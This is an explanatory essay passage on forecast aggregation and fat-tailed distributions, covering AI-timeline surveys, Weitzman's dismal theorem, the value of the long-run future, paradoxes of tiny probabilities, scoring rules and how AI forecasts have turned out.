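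Taking the median of the probabilities in each year gives the same curve as taking the median of the years for each probability. With an odd number of people and continuous, rising curves, the proof is short. The median probability in year $t$ is at least $p$ exactly when more than half the people have reached $p$ by year $t$, which is exactly when the median of their dates for $p$ is no later than $t$. Adamczewski suspected that this equivalence was a theorem, and *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that it holds under certain conditions. By the same argument, it doesn't matter whether people work in years or log years.

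According to the same abstract, the median is better calibrated than the mean if the experts are independent and well calibrated. That condition is doubtful for AI researchers, whose answers depend so much on how the question is worded. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly for convenience.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
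| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(This is Adamczewski's own calculation, which puts the occupation median at 2110 instead of the 2116 in the original analysis.)

The middle 60% of his combined forecast spans 55 years, compared with 79 years for tasks alone and almost eight centuries for occupations. The combined forecast is narrower than either original curve, even though the two sets of answers strongly disagree. An equal linear pool of the original curves would average their 80% and 50% chances by 2110 to give 65%, while his combined forecast has already passed 80% by then.

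The median can also be unstable when opinion splits into two camps. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many respondents gave probabilities near zero and many others near one. If 51% are in the first camp, the median is near zero, but it jumps to near one if a few of them change their minds. The mean gives weight to both camps, so it is easier to defend for a decision about the event, as it was for the reviewers' estimates of P(doom).

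Adamczewski shows the disagreement by reporting the middle half of individual answers alongside the combined curve. This range runs from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Earlier charts of the survey instead showed a 95% confidence interval for the mean. That interval is narrow because the survey had many respondents, and a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

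These dates describe opinion in 2023 and shouldn't be used as a current forecast. Opinion had already moved quickly by then. Epoch AI's curve for the 2022 survey had a median of 2059, 12 years later than the 2023 median for tasks.

### Why the family may still matter in the tails

The choice of distribution family hardly mattered in the middle of the curve. Respondents gave points between 10% and 90%, or for dates up to 50 years away, so any reasonable curve has to pass close to those points. Further out, the choice does matter, as it did for accident damage.

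Suppose someone gives a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50 years, like the median answers for tasks. Three families can match both points exactly:

| Family | Chance within 5 years | Years until an 80% chance | Chance of a wait over 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamma | 9% | 38 | about 1 in 120,000 |
| Lognormal | 3% | 37 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| Log-logistic | 3% | 36 | about 1 in 250 |

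The dates for an 80% chance are within about two years of each other, but the chances of a wait over 200 years differ by a factor of nearly 500. The gamma comes closest to the median answer of a 10% chance within five years, but that isn't evidence about its upper tail. Combining many such curves doesn't solve the problem, because a linear pool's tail decays as slowly as the fattest tail in the group. An analyst who switches everyone's distribution from gamma to log-logistic therefore also changes the group's tail.

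For example, Epoch AI fitted gamma curves to ten forecasts in its review of timelines, which mostly covers forecasts from 2022 and earlier. It made the same distinction as Sevilla, combining the five explicit models with a linear pool and the five judgment-based forecasts with the geometric mean of odds in each year.

| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
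| Explicit models, linear pool | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Judgments, geometric mean of odds | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

The 10% dates are seven years apart, while the 90% dates are more than nine centuries apart. Much of this difference comes from the forecasts themselves, because several of the models give a large chance that AI takes centuries. But Epoch AI warns that the combined result for the models is sensitive to the weights and even more so to the pooling rule. The judgments are less affected because their tails are lighter and they disagree less. The 3022 date also depends on extending gamma curves centuries past the last probabilities the models supplied, so it is much less trustworthy than the 2032 date in the same row.

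## The value of the future and averages ruled by the tail

A linear pool keeps the fattest tail in the group, and that tail may supply most of the pool's mean. The same thing can happen within one person's distribution. In a lognormal whose logarithm has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top share $q$ of outcomes supplies

$$\Phi(\sigma - z_q)$$

of the mean. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of a standard normal, and $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal exceeds with probability $q$, which is 2.33 for the top 1%. For a Pareto with a tail index $\alpha$ above 1, the share is $q^{1-1/\alpha}$.

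| Distribution | Share of the mean from the top 1% | From the top 0.1% | Chance of an outcome below the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, mean 50, standard deviation 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 50% |
| Lognormal, $\sigma = 1.4$ | 18% | 5% | 76% |
| Pareto, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 22% | 10% | 81% |
| Pareto, $\alpha = 1.1$ | 66% | 53% | 93% |
| Lognormal, $\sigma = 3$ | 75% | 46% | 93% |

With $\sigma = 3$, the 90% range runs from 1/139 of the median to 139 times the median. A forecaster with that range gets three-quarters of her mean from the top 1% of outcomes, so learning more about the other 99% hardly changes it.

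### Simulations that miss the mean

People often estimate a mean by drawing thousands of random values and averaging them. A lognormal with a median of 1 and $\sigma = 3$ has a mean of 90, and the top 0.1% of its values lie above about 10,600. A simulation of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of containing no value that large. Simulations without such a value average about 48, roughly half the true mean. For a standard error of a tenth of the mean, an analyst needs about 610 draws when $\sigma$ is 1.4 and about 810,000 when it is 3. An error estimate computed from the same draws is little help, because when no huge value turns up, the mean and the estimated error are both too small.

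Fat tails are worse. If $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the typical error shrinks only as $n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of draws. Halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many draws when $\alpha = 1.1$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the sample mean grows roughly as $n^{1/\alpha-1}$. For the accident with $\alpha = 0.64$, 100 times as many draws will typically give a mean about 13 times as large.

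The average of a million independent draws from a standard Cauchy distribution has the same distribution as a single draw. A single draw has the characteristic function $E[e^{itX}] = e^{-|t|}$, so the average of $n$ independent draws has the characteristic function $(e^{-|t|/n})^n = e^{-|t|}$.

The Cauchy's mean is undefined rather than infinite, because its positive values alone have an infinite average and its negative values alone have an average of minus infinity. If we ignore values outside $-a$ to $a$, the mean is 0, but if we ignore values outside $-a$ to $2a$, it approaches 0.22 as $a$ grows. An undefined mean can't be compared with other means, whereas an infinite mean is higher than every finite one. This could matter for the long-run future, where both the good and the bad outcomes may have very fat tails.

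### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Infinite averages can also come from ordinary-looking assumptions. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) derived one from a standard model of how people value future income, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

Let $C$ be consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1. Economists often use the utility function

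$$U(C) = \frac{C^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta},$$

where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value, which makes utility $-1/C$. An extra unit of consumption is then worth $C^{-\eta}$, so it is worth 10,000 times as much to a society that has only 1% of today's consumption. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose $\ln C$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and a known standard deviation $s$. The average worth of an extra unit of future consumption is $E[C^{-\eta}] = e^{-\eta\mu + \eta^2 s^2/2}$, which is finite.
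2. Nobody knows $s$. Weitzman gives it a prior proportional to $s^{-k}$ and updates on $n$ observations. For large $s$, the posterior falls roughly as $s^{-(n+k)}$.
3. Averaging the normal curves over this posterior turns the distribution of $\ln C$ into a Student-t, whose tails follow a power law.
4. The average worth of an extra unit now requires averaging $e^{\eta^2 s^2/2}$ over the posterior for $s$. If $n+k = 10$ and $\eta = 2$, going from $s = 2$ to $s = 4$ cuts the density by a factor of about 1,000 but multiplies the exponential by about 26 billion. The average is infinite.

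Expected utility is minus infinity by the same argument. More observations make the power law steeper, but no finite number of them changes the result. A Student-t distribution for the logarithm of accident damage produced the same infinite mean, with damage in place of $1/C$.

Weitzman didn't conclude that society should spend everything on climate policy. He made the answer finite by putting a floor under consumption, below which society no longer exists. The floor depends on $\lambda$, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. With $\lambda = 100$, it would give up about 1% of its consumption to remove a risk of one in 10,000. If $\eta = 2$ and the probability of destruction is $q$, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk is

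$$w = \frac{q\lambda}{1+q\lambda}.$$

For a probability of 0.5%:

| $\lambda$ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

A value of 100 roughly matches what people pay to reduce the risk of their own deaths. Weitzman presumed the figure for civilisation was much higher, and used 1,000 as an example. The floor makes the answer finite, but that answer depends on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. A simulation also has to include futures in which consumption falls by 99% or more, which no climate model did at the time.

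Weitzman took 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Their 95% quantiles averaged 7°C. After roughly allowing for greenhouse gases that warming might release from soils and permafrost, he put the chance of warming above 10°C at 5% and above 20°C at 1%. He called these figures unbelievably crude. Replying to critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

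### What the replies assume

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, accepted that tails sometimes matter enormously but thought the dismal theorem needed very strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses the example of a rule for how far from a fault line people must build. A planner works out the distance needed for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. Usually the distance soon settles. If it settles slowly, the tail matters but there is still a best distance. Under the conditions of the dismal theorem, the distance keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400, 1,000 and beyond, so there is no best distance.

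Nordhaus's simplified model makes $1/C$ follow a Pareto with some tail index $a$. Expected utility is then finite if $\eta < a+1$, and the average worth of an extra unit is finite if $\eta < a$. To estimate $a$, he collected falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1% of the ten-year periods. The estimates of $a$ were mostly around 4, which makes both averages finite when $\eta = 2$. (He says that with an index of 3, the worth of an extra unit becomes infinite only when $\eta$ reaches 4. The correct threshold is 3, because his formula uses the exponent of the density while his data give the exponent of the cumulative curve.)

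For the worst collapses, where output fell by more than 70%, the estimate was only 2.4, which is less than one standard error above 2 (the standard error was at least 0.75). The data also come from single countries that could often trade with others or receive aid, which wouldn't be possible if the whole world collapsed. And a Pareto for $1/C$ has a much thinner tail than Weitzman's distribution, which puts the power law on the logarithm of consumption. Nordhaus's evidence is a good reason to doubt that the expected loss is infinite, but it gives little information about how bad a global catastrophe could be.

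Nordhaus also tried to set an upper limit on the warming in the distribution. In 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together. Since warming also releases carbon dioxide, this relationship should exaggerate how strongly the gas warms the planet. It implies about 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, so he would cut off the distribution near 12°C. He also objected to Weitzman averaging 95% quantiles across studies. If one study has 10 observations and another 10,000, this average is more than fifteen times as far from the centre as the quantile from the combined data. The objection is right if the studies have independent errors, but weaker if they share data and methods.

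In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), the economist Antony Millner sorts the criticisms into three groups and finds that two of them can be answered by changing the model.

One group says that the theorem has no consequences for policy. If society can send consumption to the future with certainty, an infinite value for the first extra unit means only that it should send some, and the best amount is still finite. Millner replies that climate policy offers no such certainty. Cutting emissions changes the odds of a catastrophe but doesn't remove them. He supposes that the density of warming $T$ falls as $T^{-g}$ and that consumption falls as $T^{-\gamma}$ at high temperatures. The average is then finite only if

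$$g > 1 + \gamma(\eta - 1).$$

With $g = 2$, from a simple model of climate feedbacks, and $\gamma = 2$, from Nordhaus's climate model, $\eta$ has to be below 1.5 to avoid the infinity. With a steeper damage curve that Weitzman once estimated, where $\gamma$ is about 6.7, $\eta$ has to be below 1.15. So the infinity can return for policy choices even if risk aversion is moderate.

The second group disputes the fat tail. A more sensitive climate takes longer to finish warming, so the temperature at any given date may have an upper limit even if the eventual warming does not. Millner accepts this but points out that a limit on temperature doesn't imply a limit on damage. If consumption would reach zero at some temperature, and there is any chance of reaching that temperature, expected utility is minus infinity whenever $\eta$ is at least 1. Standard damage formulas avoid this result only because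 they keep consumption above zero even at temperatures high enough to boil blood.

He also notes that Weitzman's prior for $s$ isn't the only reasonable one, and that a maximum-entropy argument would give an exponential prior. That prior removes the power law, but the average in Weitzman's normal model is still infinite, because $e^{-s}$ falls more slowly than $e^{\eta^2 s^2/2}$ rises. For the average to be finite, the prior has to fall faster than a normal curve with standard deviation $1/\eta$, which is a strong claim about something nobody has measured.

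Millner thinks that only the third group of criticisms, about the utility function, succeeds. In an earlier example from Nordhaus, a utility function that falls to minus infinity as consumption reaches zero implies that society should pay \$10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, which nobody would do. Economists chose this function for ordinary changes in income, and there is no evidence that it applies to extinction. Millner shows that a more general family of functions keeps the average finite, and makes it fairly insensitive to the tail for plausible parameters.

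Averaging people's preferences may not tell us how bad a catastrophe is. Millner proves that social welfare can have no lower limit even if each person's utility has one, much as a set of finite losses can have an infinite mean. The most risk-averse people could then determine the result, however few they are. The usual models also ignore that a catastrophe changes how many people exist. Millner prefers to add up everyone's welfare above some critical level, which gives catastrophes less weight.

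### Shapes for the value of the future

Weitzman's model covers losses from one cause. For the whole long-run future, people disagree even about the rough shape of the distribution.

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value* describes a common story among people who worry about AI. Somebody builds an extremely powerful AI. If it has the goals its makers intended, the result is close to utopia, and if it doesn't, everyone dies. The distribution of the future's value then has two humps, one near zero and one near the best possible outcome. The author expects something more like today's world, with compromises between many people and groups. AI may improve gradually, giving society time to adapt, and it may be superhuman at mathematics without being superhuman at everything. Making AI safe may also be fairly easy, and humanity may never attempt the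 most ambitious moral goals. These are reasons to put more probability between the two extremes, though the essay lists them briefly and without much evidence.

The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt the upper hump for another reason. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), their essay in the series *Better Futures*, gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. It defines the values in between by gambles, so a future is worth 0.4 if it is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best future and a 60% chance of extinction.

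One argument is that a single moral mistake could waste most of the future's value, even if everyone is rich and content. People might mistreat digital minds, promote the wrong kind of happiness or settle only a tiny part of the reachable universe. A toy model treats the future's value as the product of independent factors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With five factors, the mean is 0.031, the median is 0.009, and only about one future in a thousand reaches 0.48. The best tenth of futures account for more than half of the mean.

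The shape of the distribution affects what seems worth doing. Moorhouse and MacAskill write the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the average value if it does. In the table below, humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and 1 is the highest value possible.

| Value if humanity survives | Median | Mean | Gain from one more percentage point of survival |
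| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the best, Beta(19, 1) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| One broad hump, Beta(3, 3) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Product of five factors | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.0003 |
| Power law from 0.0001 with $\alpha = 1$, capped at 1 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Product of five factors, one of them between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row, together with the 20% chance of extinction, gives the two-humped distribution. Raising the average value of surviving futures by 0.01 increases expected value by 0.008 in every row. That is slightly less than the gain from an extra percentage point of survival in the first row, and far more in the last three. But this improvement might be much harder to achieve in those three rows, since it means improving the average future by a third in the third row and by a factor of ten in the fourth.

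The last row addresses an objection in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, which points out that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction. If just one factor, such as whether most lives are worth living, can be negative, half of the futures become negative and the mean falls to zero. Leaving out negative values seems a serious gap in the toy model, although Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss negative futures elsewhere in the essay.

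The case for a power law comes from the possible scale of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill say about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that fills only our galaxy achieves one 20-billionth of the possible value. They think value per unit of resources probably has a fat tail too, because the best experiences seem to be far better than typical ones. They add that even someone unsure whether the tail is fat should use a fat-tailed distribution, for the same reason that a linear pool keeps the fattest tail.

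Even so, the mean need not be low. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, compares a great future to an aircraft. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for those arrangements. The toy model treats its factors as independent, so it leaves out people who are trying to get all of them right. A low-value future also need not be bleak. According to a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, today's world with all the harm removed might still achieve only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value.

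### Combining judgments of value

Much of the disagreement about the future's value is moral. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on or near Earth. They give it an illustrative value of 0.0001 if value grows in proportion to resources, and 0.8 if value has an upper limit that such a world nearly reaches.

Someone who is unsure between such views might average them, but the result depends on how she scales them. Suppose there are three equally likely views. On all three, extinction has value 0 and the best future has value 1, but the worst feasible future has value −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third. A cautious plan has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. A bolder plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst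 future. The cautious plan averages 0.53 and the bolder one about −333, which is far worse than extinction. When Moorhouse and MacAskill instead scale the views by comparing them in pairs, using outcomes whose value both views in a pair seem to agree on, the bolder plan scores far higher than the cautious one.

They think it is a mistake to fix the scale by using extinction and the best future as its endpoints. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On that scale, this discovery would have made the view that sets no upper limit on value a billion times less influential in any choice between outcomes of known size. It is hard to see why a larger universe should make that view matter less.

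Researchers who share many values can also disagree by large factors about much more ordinary things, such as the value of a research document. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, to value 15 very different research documents. Each spent one to two hours with an app that showed two documents at a time and asked how much more valuable one was than the other. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, explains that such questions are more concrete than questions about the value of a single item, and that the answers can be turned into a common set of values. The answers can also be checked for consistency. If A is worth ten times as much as B, and B ten times as much as C, then A should be worth 100 times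 as much as C.

The answers varied greatly between researchers, and the same researcher often gave different answers when the app presented similar comparisons differently. Sempere suggests that people in the movement may not have well-developed views about the value of different projects. According to the discussion under his post, one researcher valued the most valuable document about $10^5$ times as highly as the least valuable, and another valued it more than $10^{12}$ times as highly. Six people are too few to show how much experts disagree in general, but these six knew the field well and were judging existing work, which is surely easier than judging the value of the long-run future.

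The geometric mean, which is useful for combining odds, fails for these wide-ranging estimates if some projects might do harm, because their values can then be negative. The geometric mean of 100 and −1 would be the square root of −100, which isn't a real number. For estimates of −100, −100 and 1, the cube root of the product is about 22, which is positive even though two of the three people think the project is very harmful. The ordinary mean of those three estimates is about −66.

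The same discussion describes this problem with estimates whose means weren't always positive, and solves it with a mixture of the distributions. A mixture allows negative values, but the person with the widest range can dominate its mean. Expressing each person's values as shares of their total can prevent this by giving everyone equal influence. This works badly when positive and negative values nearly cancel, because the shares become enormous. Sempere later ran a similar experiment on Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants, this time asking for distributions instead of single numbers.

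### What each remedy costs

*Bounded utility* limits how much any outcome can count. It prevents infinite averages and resolves Nordhaus's asteroid example. It also avoids an awkward implication of unbounded views, that we should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction.

But someone has to choose the limit, and as with Weitzman's floor, the result can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose good and bad things each have their own limit, and the world already contains so much suffering that it is near the lower one. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that adding an unlimited amount of suffering in return for a small benefit could then count as an improvement. If there is no lower limit, even a tiny proportion of suffering in a huge civilisation can outweigh everything good in it. And if the limit applies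 to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution may be so small that the curve is almost straight over that range and the limit makes no practical difference.

*Truncation* ignores outcomes beyond a certain size. As with caps on accident damage, the mean then depends on the cutoff. Weitzman objects that cutting off the tail only because it is speculative treats a small, imprecise probability as exactly zero. Truncation can also make a policy look useless if its main benefit is to prevent the outcomes that the analyst removed.

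*Discounting tiny probabilities* means treating any chance below some threshold as zero. The result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. A 1% risk of catastrophe could consist of 100,000 scenarios, each with a chance of one in 10 million. If the threshold is one in a million, a person who considers them separately ignores the whole 1%. To avoid this, she has to decide which scenarios count as the same outcome.

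Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty goes beyond thresholds. Suppose a person has a guaranteed prize and can repeatedly swap it for one that is ten times as good but 1% less likely to arrive. Each swap looks excellent. After 1,374 swaps, her chance of getting the prize is just above one in a million. If she ignores chances below one in a million, the next swap makes the gamble worthless to her, even though the prize is ten times as good and the chance has hardly changed. If she accepts every swap, she ends up preferring an almost certain loss to a guaranteed good. To avoid both results, her preferences must be intransitive, so that she prefers each gamble to the one before but doesn't prefer the last to the first. Every way of valuing gambles has one of these three problems, so choosing one means deciding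 which problem is easiest to accept.

Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) examines how much this matters for efforts to improve the far future. Its models include events that could cancel the effects of what people do today. If such events have a constant chance $r$ each year, the effects last $1/r$ years on average. Suppose a planner is 99.9% confident that $r$ is 1% and assigns the remaining 0.1% to $r$ being one in a billion. The average duration is then about a million years, nearly all of it from the 0.1% chance. If she ignores probabilities below 1%, the average is 100 years.

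Tarsney finds that the case for focusing on the far future is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some assumptions it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Ignoring tiny probabilities matters most to people who think the effects of present actions will almost certainly fade, so it doesn't refute the case in general.

Reporting quantiles makes a simulation much more reliable. With 1,000 draws from a standard Cauchy, the sample median has a standard error of about 0.05, while the sample mean does not converge, however many draws are taken. Quantiles also show how much of the distribution lies between the extremes, which a mean does not show.

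But quantiles don't show how large the outcomes beyond them could be, as with the two analysts whose ranges for cyberattack damage were identical. Quantiles also can't simply be added, since the median total of several projects usually differs from the sum of their medians. A planner with a fixed budget needs to weigh rare outcomes against common ones, and the median, unlike the mean, doesn't reflect how large the rare ones are.

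## Checking whether the choice of distribution mattered

Before someone acts on a distribution, she should find out whether another curve that fits her judgments equally well would lead her to act differently. This usually takes only a few minutes with a spreadsheet:

1. Draw some values from the curve and ask whether the forecaster believes them.
2. Read back quantiles that she never gave.
3. Fit a second family to the same points.
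4. Work out the decision with each curve.

### Two grants and three curves

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a funder accepts the AGI forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. As worked out earlier, this means roughly a 20% chance by the end of 2039 (13 years away) and a 60% chance by the end of 2065 (39 years away). A lognormal through those two points has a median of 30 years and $\sigma = 1.0$. Ten draws from it, evenly spaced in probability, are 2032, 2037, 2042, 2047, 2053, 2061, 2071, 2086, 2112 and 2184.

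She may not believe all of these. If she thinks AGI that hasn't come by 2112 will probably never come, the last date is wrong and she needs a separate probability for "never". If her model has several uncertain inputs, she should look at complete sets of draws, because values that are plausible individually can be impossible in combination.

Next, she reads back some other probabilities and compares three families that match her two points exactly.

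| Family | By end of 2029 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2050 | Before 2100 | Wait over 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lognormal | 1.1% | 3.6% | 41% | 81% | 3% |
| Log-logistic | 2.2% | 5.0% | 40% | 81% | 4% |
| Weibull | 3.3% | 6.3% | 39% | 87% | 0.06% |

The panel's answers imply a probability of about 40% by 2050 and 80% before 2100. The 2050 figure fits all three curves, while the 2100 figure is slight evidence against the Weibull.

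The funder is considering two grants of the same size. One would found a research institute that needs five years to become useful and is worthless if AGI arrives sooner. The other would pay for a project that helps immediately but does only 70% as much good as the institute would if AGI didn't arrive first. The curves put the chance of AGI within five years at 4% to 6%, so the institute keeps 94% to 96% of its value in expectation and is the better grant under every curve. The project would be better only if that chance exceeded 30%. It does under Kokotajlo's timeline, so this decision depends on the choice of forecaster but not on the choice of distribution family.

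The other grant would pay \$2 million for an emergency plan. The plan would prevent \$100 million of harm if AGI arrives by the end of 2029 and none if it arrives later. The expected benefit is \$1.1 million with the lognormal, \$2.2 million with the log-logistic and \$3.3 million with the Weibull, so she should reject the plan under the lognormal and fund it under the other two.

She should next judge the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 directly, rather than read it off a curve. If she says 5%, none of the three curves describes her view, and she could use a mixture that includes a fast scenario. Changing the distribution family made little difference in the survey of AI researchers because the dates of interest were close to their answers, but the decision here depends on a date well before the earliest one she gave.

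### Two ways to score a distribution

Once the outcome is known, a *scoring rule* can compare forecasts. A rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best average score, by her own lights, when she reports her honest distribution. For a density $f$ and an outcome $y$, the logarithmic score is $-\ln f(y)$. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) uses the cumulative curve $F$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx.$$

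The second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, so the score measures how far the forecast's curve lies from a perfect one. If someone forecasts a single number, the score equals the absolute error. Lower is better for both scores.

Suppose two people forecast how many months a project will take. Both use a normal distribution with a mean of 30, but one uses a standard deviation of 1 and the other uses 3.

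| Outcome | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 months | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 40 months | 50.9 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| 50 months | 200.9 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.3 |

If the project takes 40 months, the narrow forecaster needs about 40 exact hits on similar questions to catch up under the logarithmic score, but only three under the CRPS. If it takes 50 months instead, the logarithmic score gap grows from 43 to 177, while the CRPS gap stays at 1.1. When the outcome is far from both forecasts, the CRPS mostly measures how far each forecast missed by, and that distance is almost the same for both people.

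The logarithmic score is better for discouraging overconfidence about extremes, but a single surprise or data error can decide a whole comparison. The CRPS is less sensitive to single outcomes and gives credit for near misses, but it is infinite for a forecast with an extremely fat tail, such as a power law with a tail index of 0.5 or less.

### Why no score can verify a tail

Even a score that reacts strongly to extreme outcomes can't confirm that a forecast has the right tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this for every proper scoring rule whose average scores are finite. Let $G$ be the true distribution and $\bar S(F,G)$ the average score of a forecast $F$ when $G$ is true. Take any $F$ with a heavier tail than $G$, and mix a small share $\lambda$ of it into $G$ to make $F_\lambda$. Then

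$$\left|\bar S(F_\lambda, G) - \bar S(G,G)\right| \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left(\bar S(G,F) - \bar S(F,F)\right).$$

The last bracket doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so the wrong forecast's disadvantage shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ does. But $F_\lambda$ has the heavier tail however small $\lambda$ is. The proof needs only two facts. The average score under a mixture is the weighted average of the average scores under its parts, and under a proper scoring rule no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution.

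The earlier forecast of accident damage shows how large the error can be. Suppose the true distribution is the lognormal with a mean of \$26.6 million, and a forecaster replaces one-thousandth of it with the Pareto with a tail index of 0.64. Her forecast now has an infinite mean. But her density is still at least 99.9% of the true one everywhere, so her logarithmic score can't be more than about 0.001 worse on any accident. Even after 1,000 accidents, the likelihood of the data under the true distribution can be at most about 2.7 times the likelihood under hers.

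Giving extra weight to extreme outcomes doesn't help, because the theorem also covers weighted scoring rules. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people often need a high quantile, or the average loss beyond it, more than the tail index, and that scores handle these better. With a hundred resolved forecasts, you can check whether about five outcomes exceeded the 95% quantile. A similar check on the 99.9% quantile takes thousands of forecasts. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that judging forecasts of rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

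### How AI forecasts have turned out

Forecasts about AI now have a short record. In 2022, a tournament on existential risk asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters 172 questions, and 38 of them have known answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI progress surprised both groups:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
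| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

We can't tell from these four results whether the distributions were centred too low or were only too narrow. All four were on the fast side, which suggests that the centres were too low, because we would expect surprises on both sides if the distributions were only too narrow. But the four questions are closely related, so a single surprise about the general pace of AI could have produced all four results even if the forecasters' central guess about that pace was reasonable.

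The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost \$7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of \$4.50 from superforecasters and \$3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So a rule such as "technology arrives sooner than forecasters think" would have improved the forecasts about AI but worsened those about climate technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

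Several later AI forecasts have also been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the problem set was tiny. A reader noted that 33% meant solving 5 of 15 problems. Forecasters also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

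In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with the 1.5 hours AI had already reached when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress that experts expected by December had come in under three weeks.

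A group with shorter timelines did better on average. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, with the results for 2025:

| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
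| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts looked only a year ahead, and medians don't show whether each person's range was wide enough. But the forecasts do show that people don't always underestimate AI, and that they can predict test scores well without predicting AI's effects on the world well.

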